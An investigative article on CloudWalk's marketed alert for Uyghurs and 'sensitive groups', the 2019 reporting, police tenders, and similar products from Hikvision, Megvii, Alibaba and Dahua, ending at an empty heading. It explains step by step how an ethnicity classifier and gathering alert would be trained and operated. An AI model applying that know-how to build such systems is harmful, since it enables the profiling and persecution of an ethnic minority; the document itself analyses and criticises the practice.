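# CloudWalk's claimed detection of Uyghurs and "sensitive groups": the 2019 reporting and the US sanctions

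## CloudWalk, face recognition and the policing of Uyghurs

In April 2019 Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face-analysis software to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and that the Chinese company CloudWalk offered in its marketing to recognise "sensitive groups". Such software singles people out for their ethnicity before anyone suspects them of anything, and at the time China was holding very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. Mozur wrote of "a new era of automated racism". Conor Healy of IPVM, a US research and news organisation that covers the video surveillance industry, quotes the phrase in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (2021).

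### The company up to 2019

CloudWalk makes face recognition software and is unrelated to the Brazilian payments company of the same name. Its founder, Zhou Xi, studied artificial intelligence in China and earned a doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to Sixth Tone's *Facial Recognition Company Founder Courts Banks for Business*, he led university teams to six wins in pattern recognition contests between 2007 and 2011. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research body, then recruited him to run a new computer vision centre at its Chongqing institute. Song (2017) writes that over two years Zhou's team there built software for trying on hairstyles and clothes, for gathering statistics on large crowds and for "face attribute analysis". A face attribute is anything that software guesses about a face other than whose it is, such as age or sex, though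 Song does not mention ethnicity.

Synced's *Interview with Dr.Zhou Xi* (2017) introduces Zhou as the only representative of the Academy's face recognition work in a strategic project called "Xinjiang security control". Zhou told the interviewer that some systems his team had designed had been running in Xinjiang and other regions since 2011, four years before he had a company. He did not say what the systems did or who operated them, so the remark is good evidence that he knew the region's security market but does not show that anything he built there sorted people by ethnicity.

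CloudWalk grew out of an idea about payments. In 2014 Zhou heard about Uniqul, a Finnish firm that let shoppers pay with their faces, and his team had its own prototype within three months. Hardly anyone used it. Zhou concluded that the technology needed a business behind it, and in 2015 he left the Academy. Sixth Tone reports that he founded CloudWalk in Chongqing that April, while the company's draft share prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2020), gives the date as 27 March 2015 and the place as Guangzhou. The accounts probably differ because CloudWalk had a Guangzhou parent and a Chongqing subsidiary. The Academy remained connected to the company through its Chongqing institute, which held shares in a firm that held shares in the subsidiary.

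CloudWalk's early funding is harder to establish. Song reports 60 million yuan of start-up capital from the technology group PCI and the investment firm Jie'ao. According to Biometric Update's *AI facial recognition firm CloudWalk Technology raises $75M in Series B funding*, CloudWalk confirmed in November 2017 that it had received 2 billion yuan ($301 million) from the Guangzhou city government in late 2016 to set up an AI image centre. A month later, a CloudWalk regional manager told Li and Zhou (2017), in *It's as simple as ABC for IAB industries*, that the local government had "offered" the 2 billion. "Offered" seems more accurate, because CloudWalk's prospectus lists total assets of 536 million yuan at the end of 2017, about a quarter of the supposed grant, and a net loss of 124 million for that year, which is much too small to account for the rest. Perhaps the city paid in stages or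 in kind.

The figures for the 2017 funding round show a similar gap. That November, CloudWalk announced a round of 500 million yuan ($75 million) led by Shunwei Capital, Oriza Holdings and Puhua Capital. The prospectus lists 374 million yuan from 14 investors, which the shareholders approved on 20 December. Some accounts put the round at $379 million, roughly the sum of the announced 500 million yuan and Guangzhou's 2 billion yuan.

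Zhou told Synced that CloudWalk concentrated on two markets, finance and security. Finance got most of the publicity. Haitong Securities became a customer in 2015, and the Agricultural Bank of China began using the software in 37 branches in September 2016. CloudWalk rented an apartment 60 metres from the Bank of China's Beijing headquarters and worked from there to win the bank's business. In May 2017 the bank started using CloudWalk's software at headquarters counters, in online banking and in its mobile app. By the end of that year CloudWalk had more than 90 banks as customers.

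CloudWalk's police business was also growing. Song counts police in 22 provinces among the company's clients in 2016, and Biometric Update's *CloudWalk raises over 500 million* gives a figure of 29 provinces by October 2018. CloudWalk was also a service provider for "Police Cloud", a programme whose aims include predicting crime. These counts cover customers for face recognition and don't show that any police force bought software for detecting Uyghurs. They do show how widely CloudWalk was working with police when Mozur's article appeared. Revenue had risen from 65 million yuan in 2017 to 484 million in 2018, and staff from 369 to 910. The first US sanctions came a year after the article, and a Shanghai share listing came three years after it.

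### Xinjiang from 2016

The Uyghurs speak a Turkic language and live mainly in Xinjiang, in China's far north-west. Radio Free Asia's *Authorities Testing Facial-Recognition Systems in Uyghur Dominated Xinjiang Region* puts their number there at more than 11 million. The Han are China's majority group.

In 2016 the Communist Party appointed Chen Quanguo as its secretary for the region. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, a 2021 press release from the U.S. Department of the Treasury, states that his measures included thousands of neighbourhood police kiosks, cameras nearly everywhere, the collection of biometric data and closer monitoring of internet use. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* gives the most detailed account of the system. Its researchers obtained a phone app that Xinjiang police used and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer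 it. The app connects officers to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a database that pools information about residents and tells police whom to investigate. Using more electricity than normal or a phone registered to somebody else could prompt an investigation. The app also marked 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, and treated often avoiding the front door as a bad sign. Police sent some of the people the platform flagged to "political education" camps.

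Most of the behaviour the app flags as suspicious is unrelated to ethnicity or religion, and Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang. Police who already have a resident's name, identity number, photograph and registered ethnicity gain little from software that guesses ethnicity from a face. The software is more useful in a city far from Xinjiang, where police may have no file on a Uyghur who has just arrived.

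The number of people the authorities detained is uncertain. Human Rights Watch cites "credible estimates" of up to one million people in the camps. The Treasury puts the figure at 1 million to 1.8 million Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other minorities since 2017, "by some estimates", but does not say whose. Neither body counted the detainees itself, and an independent count was impossible while China controlled access to the region.

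Beijing justifies aggressive surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism. Officials there say they need it against what they call the three evil forces of separatism, terrorism and extremism, and they point to attacks such as the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, the regional capital. In a March 2019 white paper, the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It denies abusing Uyghurs and has described the camps as vocational training centres. The violence was real, though its extent is hard to establish because the state controls information about it. But Human Rights Watch found that while the app prompted officers to look for violent recordings and relatives of suicide bombers, many or most of the things it flagged had no clear connection with terrorism.

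### Recognising a person and guessing an ethnicity

Journalists and officials use the phrase "facial recognition" for two different things, which causes much of the confusion about what CloudWalk sold. Face recognition matches a face to a known person's stored image. Uyghur detection guesses from a face whether someone is Uyghur, without needing to identify the person.

The early steps are the same for both. The software finds a face in the picture, locates points such as the corners of the eyes, turns the face to the front and corrects for lighting. Zhou told Synced that a face recognition system has dozens of such modules, which together must finish in about 30 milliseconds to keep up with video. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers. Engineers train the network to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different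 people.

Face recognition software compares the list of numbers computed from a new face with the lists the operator already holds for known people, and reports a match if the best similarity passes a threshold. A bank needs only one comparison, between the photograph on a customer's uploaded identity card and the face in front of the phone's camera. Police compare one face with many. China began testing an alert system that does this in southern Xinjiang in early 2017, according to an anonymous source in a Bloomberg story, which the South China Morning Post carried as *China said to be testing facial recognition system*. The system linked cameras to a database of people who had already attracted the authorities' attention and tracked their movements. Radio Free Asia tried to confirm the details with officials and could not.

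A system like that can identify only people whose images are in a database, but it can reveal a great deal about them. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student who could pass for Han, set off an alarm at a checkpoint in a Xinjiang shopping mall in 2019 when she scanned her identity card and looked into the camera. Her card recorded her as Hui, another Muslim minority. The scan linked her to an official record, so looking Han made no difference.

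Uyghur detection does not need the record. It is a classifier, a program that puts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here perhaps "Uyghur" and "not Uyghur". It gives any face, including one no camera has captured before, a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the software attaches the label without naming the person.

To train a neural network to recognise Uyghur faces, developers collect thousands of photographs and have people mark each one as Uyghur or not. At first the network's guesses are more or less random. After each batch of photographs, a training program compares the guesses with the human labels and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the errors. After many rounds, the developers test the network on labelled faces not used in training. One published example of the raw material is XJU1, a face database with no known connection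 to CloudWalk, which researchers at Xinjiang University described in 2017. They tested how well several algorithms could use it to tell the region's ethnic groups apart, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project, an academic archive.

Zhou used apples to explain the same procedure to Synced. He said a machine trained on 1,000 or 10,000 pictures of apples may recognise 90 per cent of them, missing 1,000 in every 10,000. The only explanation for a miss is a score below the threshold, such as 0.4 against 0.5, with nothing about the apple's colour or shape. The remedy is to train the machine on more pictures until it recognises about 98 per cent.

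A network trained to identify Uyghurs learns to detect whatever separated one pile of photographs from the other. That may be the shape of a face, but it may also be a headscarf, a beard or the type of camera, if these were more common in one pile. Zhou's example covers only the apples that the machine misses. The software can also produce false positives, people it wrongly puts in the group sought, and lowering the threshold to catch more of the group produces more of them. If the group is small, false positives can far outnumber correct matches. Suppose that a classifier is right 98 per cent of the time, for Uyghurs and everyone else alike, and that 100,000 people walk past a camera in a city where one in a thousand is Uyghur. It flags 98 of the 100 Uyghurs and 1,998 other people, so about nineteen in twenty of those it flags are false positives.

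Healy argues in an expert report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, that ethnicity classification and face recognition are distinct technologies, although companies often market the first as an add-on to the second. According to Healy, building the classifier is a separate process and a significant investment, because it requires a hand-assembled collection of thousands of Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of labour. If that is right, a company cannot develop Uyghur detection as a side effect of improving its face matching.

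Healy may overstate the cost. A developer with a good face recognition network can reuse most of it and train only a small classifier on top. The developer need not hire staff to label photographs either, because Chinese identity records state each person's ethnicity, and a police force willing to share them could supply both photographs and labels. But the point about intent still holds. A bank checking a customer against an identity card has no use for an ethnicity score. Someone has to choose "Uyghur" as a category, obtain faces sorted that way, train and test the classifier on them, and add a field for the result to the product. Someone also has to decide whether a high score only stores the label for later searches or sends police an alarm, and whether the alarm requires one face or several in the same place.

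## What CloudWalk's marketing claimed and what the 2019 report showed

Mozur's article appeared online on 14 April 2019. Five people with direct knowledge of the systems described them to the Times anonymously because they feared retribution, according to Foley & Lardner's *Did You Know About The Use Of AI To Profile Minorities?* (2019), a law firm's note on the article. The Times also reviewed databases that police used, procurement documents and the software companies' advertising, according to *‘Automated racism’*, from the news site The China Project. The article's evidence on CloudWalk in particular was advertising, which shows what the company offered to sell rather than what police wanted to buy or used.

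### Sanmenxia and the tenders

The best evidence of police use comes from Sanmenxia, a city in central China. Over a month in early 2019, the authorities there ran a system that checked 500,000 times whether a resident was Uyghur. Gizmodo's *'Automated Racism'* reports that the database had fields called "rec_gender", "rec_sunglasses" and "rec_uygur". The last of these recorded a Uyghur 2,834 times, or in about 0.57 per cent of checks, with images stored alongside.

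Gizmodo also writes that police identified Uyghurs 500,000 times in the month, mistaking the number of checks for the number of positive results. The 2,834 figure counts sightings rather than people, and one resident who walked past a camera every day could account for dozens. The field names suggest that the software estimated ethnicity routinely, along with sex and whether the person wore sunglasses, rather than only when an officer asked about a particular face.

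Besides Sanmenxia, police were using the technology to target Uyghurs in Hangzhou and Wenzhou, two wealthy eastern cities, and across the coastal province of Fujian. Hong Kong Free Press reproduces a Twitter post in which Mozur said the software sorts people by whether they look Uyghur, then marks the information of those who do and makes it searchable. This describes a stored label that police can look up later. None of these accounts mentions an automatic alarm in Sanmenxia or names the company that supplied the city's software.

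Police tenders, which are published requests for bids that list what a product must do, covered far more of the country. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought Uyghur detection since 2018. Police in Shaanxi, a central province, wanted a camera system that "should support facial recognition to identify Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes". Police in Yongzhou asked for software to "characterize and search whether or not someone is a Uighur". The Shaanxi police were asking for a classifier, despite the term "facial recognition", and the Yongzhou police wanted one whose results they could search.

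IPVM's own list of such tenders, compiled in November 2019, includes a December 2018 equipment tender from the police of Jingbian County in Shaanxi, which may be the one the Times quoted. But a tender shows only that police asked for something. They may have cancelled the purchase or bought a product that did not work. IPVM also notes that the documents do not make clear who was providing the software, so they do not connect CloudWalk to any of these police forces.

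Mozur also found that police had built face databases of other groups. *Chinese government starts using racist AI systems* (Flood, 2019) lists people with criminal records, people with mental illnesses, drug users, and people who had petitioned the government over grievances. Software can't tell from a face that somebody has filed a petition, so to find petitioners in a crowd, police need to match faces against a database of known petitioners. Flood seems to think that police assembled these databases to make the Uyghur-detecting algorithms work. That can't be right, or would at least be a strange approach, because photographs of petitioners don't help teach software what Uyghurs look like.

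### What CloudWalk advertised

In its marketing, CloudWalk offered to recognise "sensitive groups" and described an alert to police when Uyghurs gather in a neighbourhood. "Sensitive groups" could easily include petitioners and drug users, and recognising them would have to involve face recognition with a watchlist. The Uyghur alert sounds like a classifier, but face recognition could also produce it by matching a face to an identity record that lists ethnicity. It is unclear from the wording alone which of the two methods CloudWalk meant.

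Other accounts of the alert are short and do not quite agree. An undated post on the blog Nspirement says CloudWalk's marketing materials listed the function among the company's "advantages" and gave the example of alerting police stations if Uyghurs were to "pop up" in a neighbourhood, so a single person might be enough. The U.S. Department of the Treasury wrote in 2021 of software that alerts the authorities "if too many individuals gather in specific locations", which requires counting people. Neither account says how many people would set off the alert or over what period the software would count them. The blog post gives no source for its description and may simply have taken it from the Times, so it adds little weight.

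There is no sign that CloudWalk answered the report. The Jakarta Post's *China using AI to identify Uighurs across China* (2019), an Agence France-Presse story, says that China's Ministry of Public Security did not respond to a fax from the Times asking for comment, but it mentions no reply from CloudWalk. Neither do The China Project, Gizmodo or Flood. All four are brief summaries of a long article and could have left out a denial or a "no comment", so the omission is weak evidence that the company said nothing.

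### How the alert would work

Software has to carry out six steps in order, not just run a classifier, to produce an alert about Uyghurs gathering in a neighbourhood. A mistake at any step affects the count that reaches the police.

The software first detects faces in the video. A camera recording 25 frames a second takes 100 pictures of somebody who is in view for four seconds, so the software follows the face from frame to frame and treats the series as one sighting. It usually keeps the sharpest picture or two. People who look down, wear masks or pass in poor light may never enter the system.

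Next the software labels the face as Uyghur or not, either with a classifier or by looking the person up in identity records. It must then check whether it has already counted this person. Otherwise it would count a Uyghur resident again each time they left home or returned. The software can use the same comparison as face recognition to match each newly labelled face against earlier sightings in the neighbourhood, without knowing the person's name. If nothing matches, it adds one person to the count.

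There is some evidence that CloudWalk was good at a version of this step. Nspirement quotes a Biometric Update article reporting that a CloudWalk system scored 91.14 per cent on Market-1501, well above the previous best. Market-1501 is a public collection of photographs of pedestrians taken by several cameras. Given one picture of a pedestrian, software has to rank the others so that those of the same person come first. A score of 100 per cent would mean that it always ranked every true match above every wrong one. The test does not involve ethnicity. It is also easier in one respect than counting the people in a neighbourhood over several weeks, when their clothes may change. The pedestrians in Market-1501 wear the same clothes from one camera to the next, so software can match clothing as well as faces.

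The next step is counting, for which the operator has to decide which cameras make up a neighbourhood, how long a person stays in the count after the last sighting, and whether to include Uyghurs who already live there. If "gather" means standing together in one place, the software can count the faces in view at one moment and hardly needs to recognise repeat sightings. If it means that more Uyghurs than usual have turned up over several days, the count depends on recognising repeat sightings.

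The software then compares the count with a threshold, which may be a fixed number or an increase over what is normal for the neighbourhood. When the count reaches the threshold, the software notifies the police, probably with the stored pictures so that an officer can look at them before anyone goes out. Several Uyghur families who moved into the same street for cheap rent could set off the alert without ever having met.

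Most of this was ordinary work for a face recognition company in 2019. A bank or an airport might also pay for software that finds, compares and counts faces and sends messages. The Uyghur label was the exception, but Zhou's team had used the general technique before CloudWalk existed, in software for guessing face attributes. So it is quite plausible that CloudWalk could have built the alert it advertised. The alert's usefulness to police would have depended on how often the classifier was wrong.

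### An invented example

Suppose 2,000 different people, 10 of them Uyghur, walk past the cameras in a neighbourhood. Suppose also that the classifier is equally accurate for Uyghurs and everyone else, and that the software never counts anybody twice. These numbers are invented, but IPVM found that a 2017 draft of the Chinese government's guidelines required only 70 per cent accuracy.

At 70 per cent accuracy, the software flags 7 of the 10 Uyghurs and wrongly flags 597 of the other 1,990 people, or 30 per cent. At 90 per cent, it flags 9 Uyghurs and 199 others. The table shows the results for more accurate software, rounded to whole people.

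| Accuracy | Uyghurs flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are Uyghur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 597 | 1% |
| 90% | 9 | 199 | 4% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 2 | 83% |

If the police set the threshold at 20 people, false positives alone would set off the alert at either 70 or 90 per cent accuracy. The expected number of false positives would stay below five only if the software wrongly flagged no more than about one in 400 non-Uyghurs.

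An operator might try to avoid this by alerting police only when the number of people flagged rises above its normal level, say about 600 a week in the neighbourhood. But the number of false positives depends on how many people walk past, so the alerts would mostly reflect how busy the street was. At 70 per cent accuracy, a street market that brings in 200 extra visitors would add about 60 false positives, several times the number of Uyghurs in the whole example.

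Repeat sightings increase the error in the count if the software mistakes them for new people. If a Uyghur resident passes a camera twice a day for ten days and the software does this once in every ten sightings, it adds about two people who don't exist to the count.

One reason to be careful with this example is that an inaccurate system could still save police a lot of work. At 90 per cent accuracy, it reduces 2,000 faces to 208, including nine of the ten Uyghurs. An officer who spent five seconds on each picture would get through them in under 20 minutes, and could then send colleagues to check identity cards. The nearly 200 people flagged by mistake might never find out. Such a system would be useless as an automatic alarm but fairly efficient for drawing up a list.

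The other is that real software need not be equally accurate for both groups. The developer or the operator can accept more missed Uyghurs in exchange for fewer false positives. Sanmenxia's figures suggest that somebody did this, or that the classifier was much better than 90 per cent accurate on non-Uyghurs. If nearly everyone it checked was not Uyghur and it had wrongly flagged a tenth of them, the database would have recorded about 50,000 Uyghur sightings in the month, rather than 2,834. Assuming the lower figure covers the same 500,000 checks, the software cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.6 per cent of the non-Uyghur faces it examined.

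At the Sanmenxia rate, a system would flag about 11 of 2,000 passers-by, close to the 10 Uyghurs in the example. This doesn't establish that the software was accurate, because it could have found nearly all the Uyghurs or missed them all and flagged 11 other people. To know which, someone would have to check the flagged people against their identity records, and neither Gizmodo nor The China Project mentions such a check. The Sanmenxia figures therefore show that a police system could keep the number of flags low enough for a counting alert to be workable, but not that the flags were right or that the software was CloudWalk's.

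### How much weight the advertisement can bear

CloudWalk's marketing shows that the company presented an alert about Uyghurs as a selling point, which matters in itself. But technology companies often advertise products that are unfinished, work only in demonstrations, or would be built only if a customer ordered them. The accounts of CloudWalk's text contain no accuracy figure, no mention of a police force that had bought the alert, and no description of anyone seeing it work.

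Police in 16 provinces and regions were asking for Uyghur detection, and CloudWalk already had police customers across most of China. It therefore had a good commercial reason to build what the tenders required, which makes it more likely that the advertised product existed. The five anonymous sources may have known whether CloudWalk built it, but the published summaries do not link any of them to the company.

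Later accounts often sound more certain than this. Flood includes CloudWalk among the companies "behind the software", and The China Project counts it among five that had worked on developing the technology. IPVM's November 2019 article lists CloudWalk among companies that "developed and advertised" Uyghur analytics. All three credit the Times, so they repeat its investigation and add no evidence of their own.

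IPVM is the most important of these because it has found more company documents about Uyghur detection than anyone else, but it probably found none from CloudWalk. Healy's 2021 report to the Uyghur Tribunal, which sets out IPVM's evidence company by company, covers eleven firms and never mentions CloudWalk. The evidence includes patents, technical manuals and a confidential test report, much of it from the companies' own websites. Healy also lists an IPVM article of 26 April 2019 on Chinese companies profiling an ethnic minority. It came out twelve days after Mozur's article in the Times and had "Automated Racism" in its title, so it was most likely a response to that article. It probably contained no new evidence against CloudWalk, because IPVM was still relying on the Times for information about the company seven months later.

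## Other Uyghur detection systems and the argument over ethnic profiling

CloudWalk's alert is one of the less well documented examples of Uyghur detection. IPVM found product pages, software manuals and a test report that several other companies had left online, and some of those companies then had to explain themselves publicly.

### The draft standard and the tenders

In December 2017 IPVM found a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security for face recognition in surveillance systems. Under "face attribute recognition" it listed "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published the draft, and Healy says IPVM's discovery may be why. A national standard published that year includes "ethnicity" and "skin color" without naming any group. Healy takes "ethnicity" in such standards to mean Uyghur, and the draft makes that reading likely. The standards only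 "recommend" these features, but one supplier of the standards advises buyers to treat "recommended" as mandatory.

The draft's requirement of 70 per cent accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which faces the ministry would have tested, because a program that labelled everybody "non-Uyghur" would be more than 99 per cent accurate in most Chinese cities. IPVM expected serious errors. Software can look for glasses in a known place on the face, but it has to infer ethnicity from subtle and unreliable differences. Even software that guesses a person's sex often gets it wrong.

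IPVM listed 12 government projects, dated from January 2018 to October 2019, that required Uyghur detection. None of them was in Xinjiang. Gansu's provincial police wanted software that would automatically label every captured face with age, gender and "ethnicity (Han and Uyghur)". The list also includes projects outside ordinary police work, for a court in the southern city of Yulin, a paramilitary police unit in Qingdao, and the modernisation of old housing estates in Jiangsu.

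Later accounts have overstated what this list shows. By December 2020 IPVM was describing a dozen departments as "deploying" the technology, although its evidence was only that they had asked for it. In 2023 The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* credited IPVM with finding that Hikvision's technology tracked Uyghurs in 12 provinces. This is probably a garbled reference to the same list, which covers 11 provinces and regions and identifies no supplier.

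### Hikvision

Hikvision, a state-controlled company, is the world's largest maker of surveillance equipment. At a conference in China in 2018 it demonstrated software that labelled people as "ethnic minority", apparently without meaning to draw attention to the label. In November 2019 IPVM reported on a camera that Hikvision was advertising on its Chinese website. The camera could determine a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", and whether they had glasses, a mask, a cap or a beard. In the Chinese text, Hikvision promised at least 90 per cent accuracy for each. Google first indexed the page in April 2019, the month of Mozur's article. Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it, and declined to comment.

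One of Mozur's anonymous sources had said that Hikvision began phasing out a minority recognition function in 2018, and the company later gave the same account. According to IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, Hikvision told the Danish newspaper Politiken in 2020 that an update to the cameras' built-in software had removed the function. It added that the function "was not focused on any single ethnic group". But the deleted page named Uyghurs and was dated April 2019. Hikvision would not tell IPVM what had happened to Uyghur recognition in particular.

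In July 2022 Hikvision again claimed to have stopped. That December the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million surveillance contract that specified Hikvision products. IPVM obtained the 85-page contract. Turkistan Times' *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* (2023), reprinted from The Register, describes an order for 210 cameras, along with drones and analysis software that would sort people into "unknown", "non-minority" or "Uyghur", with no category for other minorities such as Tibetans or Kazakhs. The article states that Hikvision received the $6 million, but The China Project corrected its story to say that the contract did not go directly to Hikvision.

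The contract describes Uyghur detection as part of the software's "standard configuration". This makes it stronger evidence about Hikvision than about Chengmai, because a standard feature would presumably go to every buyer of that software. The officials in Chengmai may have wanted cameras and got the Uyghur label with them.

Hikvision told The Register it was "an undeniable fact" that its products had no minority recognition function, and that it had not developed one since 2018. Three months later, in October 2023, Rollet and Kashga (2023) reported in *Hikvision allegedly deploys "ethnic minority" detecting video surveillance technology* that a current Hikvision guide for programmers listed "are they an ethnic minority" among the things its software could analyse, and Hikvision deleted that reference too.

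In November 2023 IPVM asked about a project at Minjiang University in Fujian, which it said included "fasting month" alerts for "ethnic minority students". Hikvision's *Partner Letter* (2023) confirms that a subsidiary was the general contractor. According to the letter, the subsidiary and the university considered the conflict with human rights during the tender and left the alerts out, so nobody developed or deployed them. That may well be true, but it means somebody had proposed them. Such alerts would not need an ethnicity classifier, since a university already knows who its students are.

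Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. Engineers copy old manuals into new ones, and officials copy manufacturers' descriptions into contracts, so documents can mention a feature for years after it was abandoned. That would explain a stray line in a programmers' guide better than a claim of 90 per cent accuracy on a camera page. Someone outside the company would have to run the Chengmai software to settle the question.

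### Huawei, Megvii and Alibaba

The best evidence that a Uyghur alarm existed as working software comes from a test by Huawei, the telecommunications company, and Megvii, a face recognition company that competes with CloudWalk. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential report on the test, dated 8 January 2018, which IPVM found on Huawei's European website. The two companies checked dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's face recognition software on Huawei's cameras, servers and cloud platform. The software passed the tests for "Uyghur alert" and for determining ethnicity as part of "face attribute analysis".

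This was an interoperability test, which checks that one company's software runs on another company's machines. A pass suggests that the software could produce an alarm, but we can't tell from a pass how often the alarm would have been right. The report does not mention any place where police used it.

Huawei deleted the report and told IPVM that it was "simply a test" which had "not seen real-world application". The company said it supplied only general-purpose products for such tests, not custom algorithms or applications. A week later, it said it opposed all discrimination, did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and was investigating. Megvii replied that its products were "not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups" and that its business was people's safety and well-being, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign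 ministry called IPVM's report "purely slander". It said public face recognition in China was legal, helped prevent crime, had support from people of all ethnic groups and went no further than it did in America and Europe. It also said the measures were "not targeting any particular ethnic groups".

Huawei's first answer may be sincere, but Huawei is not in the best position to know whether it is true. The alarm was part of Megvii's software, which Megvii could sell to police on other companies' machines without Huawei knowing. Megvii's answer is hard to believe because its software had passed a test of a function called "Uyghur alert", and in June 2019 the company applied for a patent on a system that would classify people as "Han, Uyghur, non-Han, non-Uyghur, and unknown".

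Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had applied for a similar patent in July 2018, with Han and Uyghur as the only two results. Zhou had worked at the Academy before founding CloudWalk, but the Academy is enormous and Healy does not name the institute involved, so the patent doesn't connect CloudWalk to the invention.

Alibaba, best known for online shopping, also runs China's largest cloud computing service, which offered commercial clients software for screening pictures and videos. The programmers' guide listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the attributes the software could detect. A website that switched the feature on could have any video with a Uyghur face flagged for review. Radio Free Asia's *Alibaba Cloud Services Offered Racial Profiling of Uyghurs to Commercial Clients* quotes IPVM's example of a Uyghur woman describing her first day at university.

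TNW's *Alibaba offered clients 'Uighur-detection-as-a-service,' study finds* (2020) reports that Alibaba said it was "dismayed to learn" that its cloud division had developed the feature "in a testing environment". The company said that no customer had deployed the technology, that it had never intended anyone to use it against particular ethnic groups and would not permit this, and that it had removed every ethnic label from its products. But the feature was in documentation for customers. Borak's *Alibaba says Uygur-tracking facial recognition violates company values, removes software*, published in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, reports that the website's sample code also mentioned Uyghurs. Companies don't usually publish sample code for features that customers cannot use, though it is quite possible that no customer ever used this one.

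### What this adds to the claim about CloudWalk

The closest match to CloudWalk's alert comes from Dahua, the second-largest maker of surveillance equipment. A December 2019 company document describes "real-time Uyghur warnings" in Dahua's policing software, which could automatically send police a report when it classified a single face on camera as Uyghur. Healy's account of the companies' documents does not describe any system that counts Uyghurs as they gather, so that part of CloudWalk's advertisement has no known parallel.

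These cases confirm that there was demand from police. They also make it more likely that CloudWalk had a real product, because a direct competitor's alarm had passed a test more than a year before Mozur's article.

They do not show that CloudWalk delivered anything. If anything, the number of other suppliers makes it harder to connect CloudWalk to a system like Sanmenxia's, because any of those suppliers could have built it.

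### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most recent documents to specify the function seem to be the Chengmai contract and the programmers' guide of 2023. The apparent lack of later documents is weak evidence that police have lost interest, because IPVM says China has sharply restricted access to such documents.

Kang (2025), in the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, found that in 2019 Dell used its Chinese social media account to promote an AI-powered laptop with "all-race recognition". According to the AP's detailed findings, Dell's partner was Yitu, another Chinese face recognition company, and the laptop was meant for police. Dell replied that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export rules, which doesn't address the feature.

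*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the research group C4ADS, maps purchases of surveillance technology in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The report draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). Kondi concludes that all four regions share the same surveillance architecture. The report is good evidence that the state is still buying surveillance technology, but not that it is buying classifiers for Uyghur faces.

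Recent findings suggest that police can now single people out in other ways. Researchers at ASPI, an Australian think tank, wrote in The Strategist that the Chinese government is funding language models for Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor what people say online. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026) describes a demonstration version of a police system for the city of Zhangjiakou that tracks named foreigners through their train seats, purchases and face scans at ski resorts.

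### Profiling and persecution

Hardly anyone defends Uyghur detection in public. The foreign ministry denied that China targets any ethnic group. Xinjiang's government told Kang the same in 2025, adding that it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and respects citizens' privacy. Alibaba said that ethnic profiling violated its values. These responses dispute the facts without defending profiling, and they are hard to reconcile with tenders that specify "Uyghur" by name.

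Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador whom Hikvision hired to review its human rights record, came closer to excusing the practice. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reports on a recording in which he said that the language of one Xinjiang contract "identified Uyghurs" as a group. According to The China Project, he warned that "the Western world would not accept" this and attributed the company's conduct to a "blind spot". But China joined the UN convention against racial discrimination in 1981, so the objection is not only a Western one.

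Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told IPVM that Uyghur detection was "much stronger" than racial profiling or prejudice, because it used automated technology to target one group "for the purpose of persecution". In ordinary racial profiling, police are looking for criminals and wrongly treat ethnicity as a sign of guilt. They might stop if shown that this did not help them catch anyone. But if the aim is to control Uyghurs as a group, the software serves its buyers' purpose even if it never finds a criminal.

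Wang's argument therefore depends on what police do with the results. A Uyghur label on a stored image is not persecution in itself, and there is little public evidence of what happened to the people whom police in cities like Sanmenxia labelled. But the same state was holding very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps, often for ordinary religious practice, so its police are unlikely to have wanted to find Uyghurs elsewhere for an unrelated and harmless reason.

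Counter-terrorism, the most obvious legitimate reason for detecting Uyghurs, is a weak justification even on the government's own figures. The government says it arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang. If all of them were guilty and Uyghur, they would make up about one in 850 of the region's Uyghurs. A perfect Uyghur detector would therefore flag around 849 innocent people for each terrorist, and it would miss any terrorist who was not Uyghur.

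A harder case is the search for a particular suspect. A 2019 patent application by SenseTime, another Chinese face recognition company, gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard". Police in many countries circulate descriptions like that after a crime, and it seems strange to let an officer use one but not a computer. But for the search to work quickly, the system must have already labeled everyone who passed the cameras, and the same labels would let police list every Uyghur who came to town that week.

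### Would better accuracy help?

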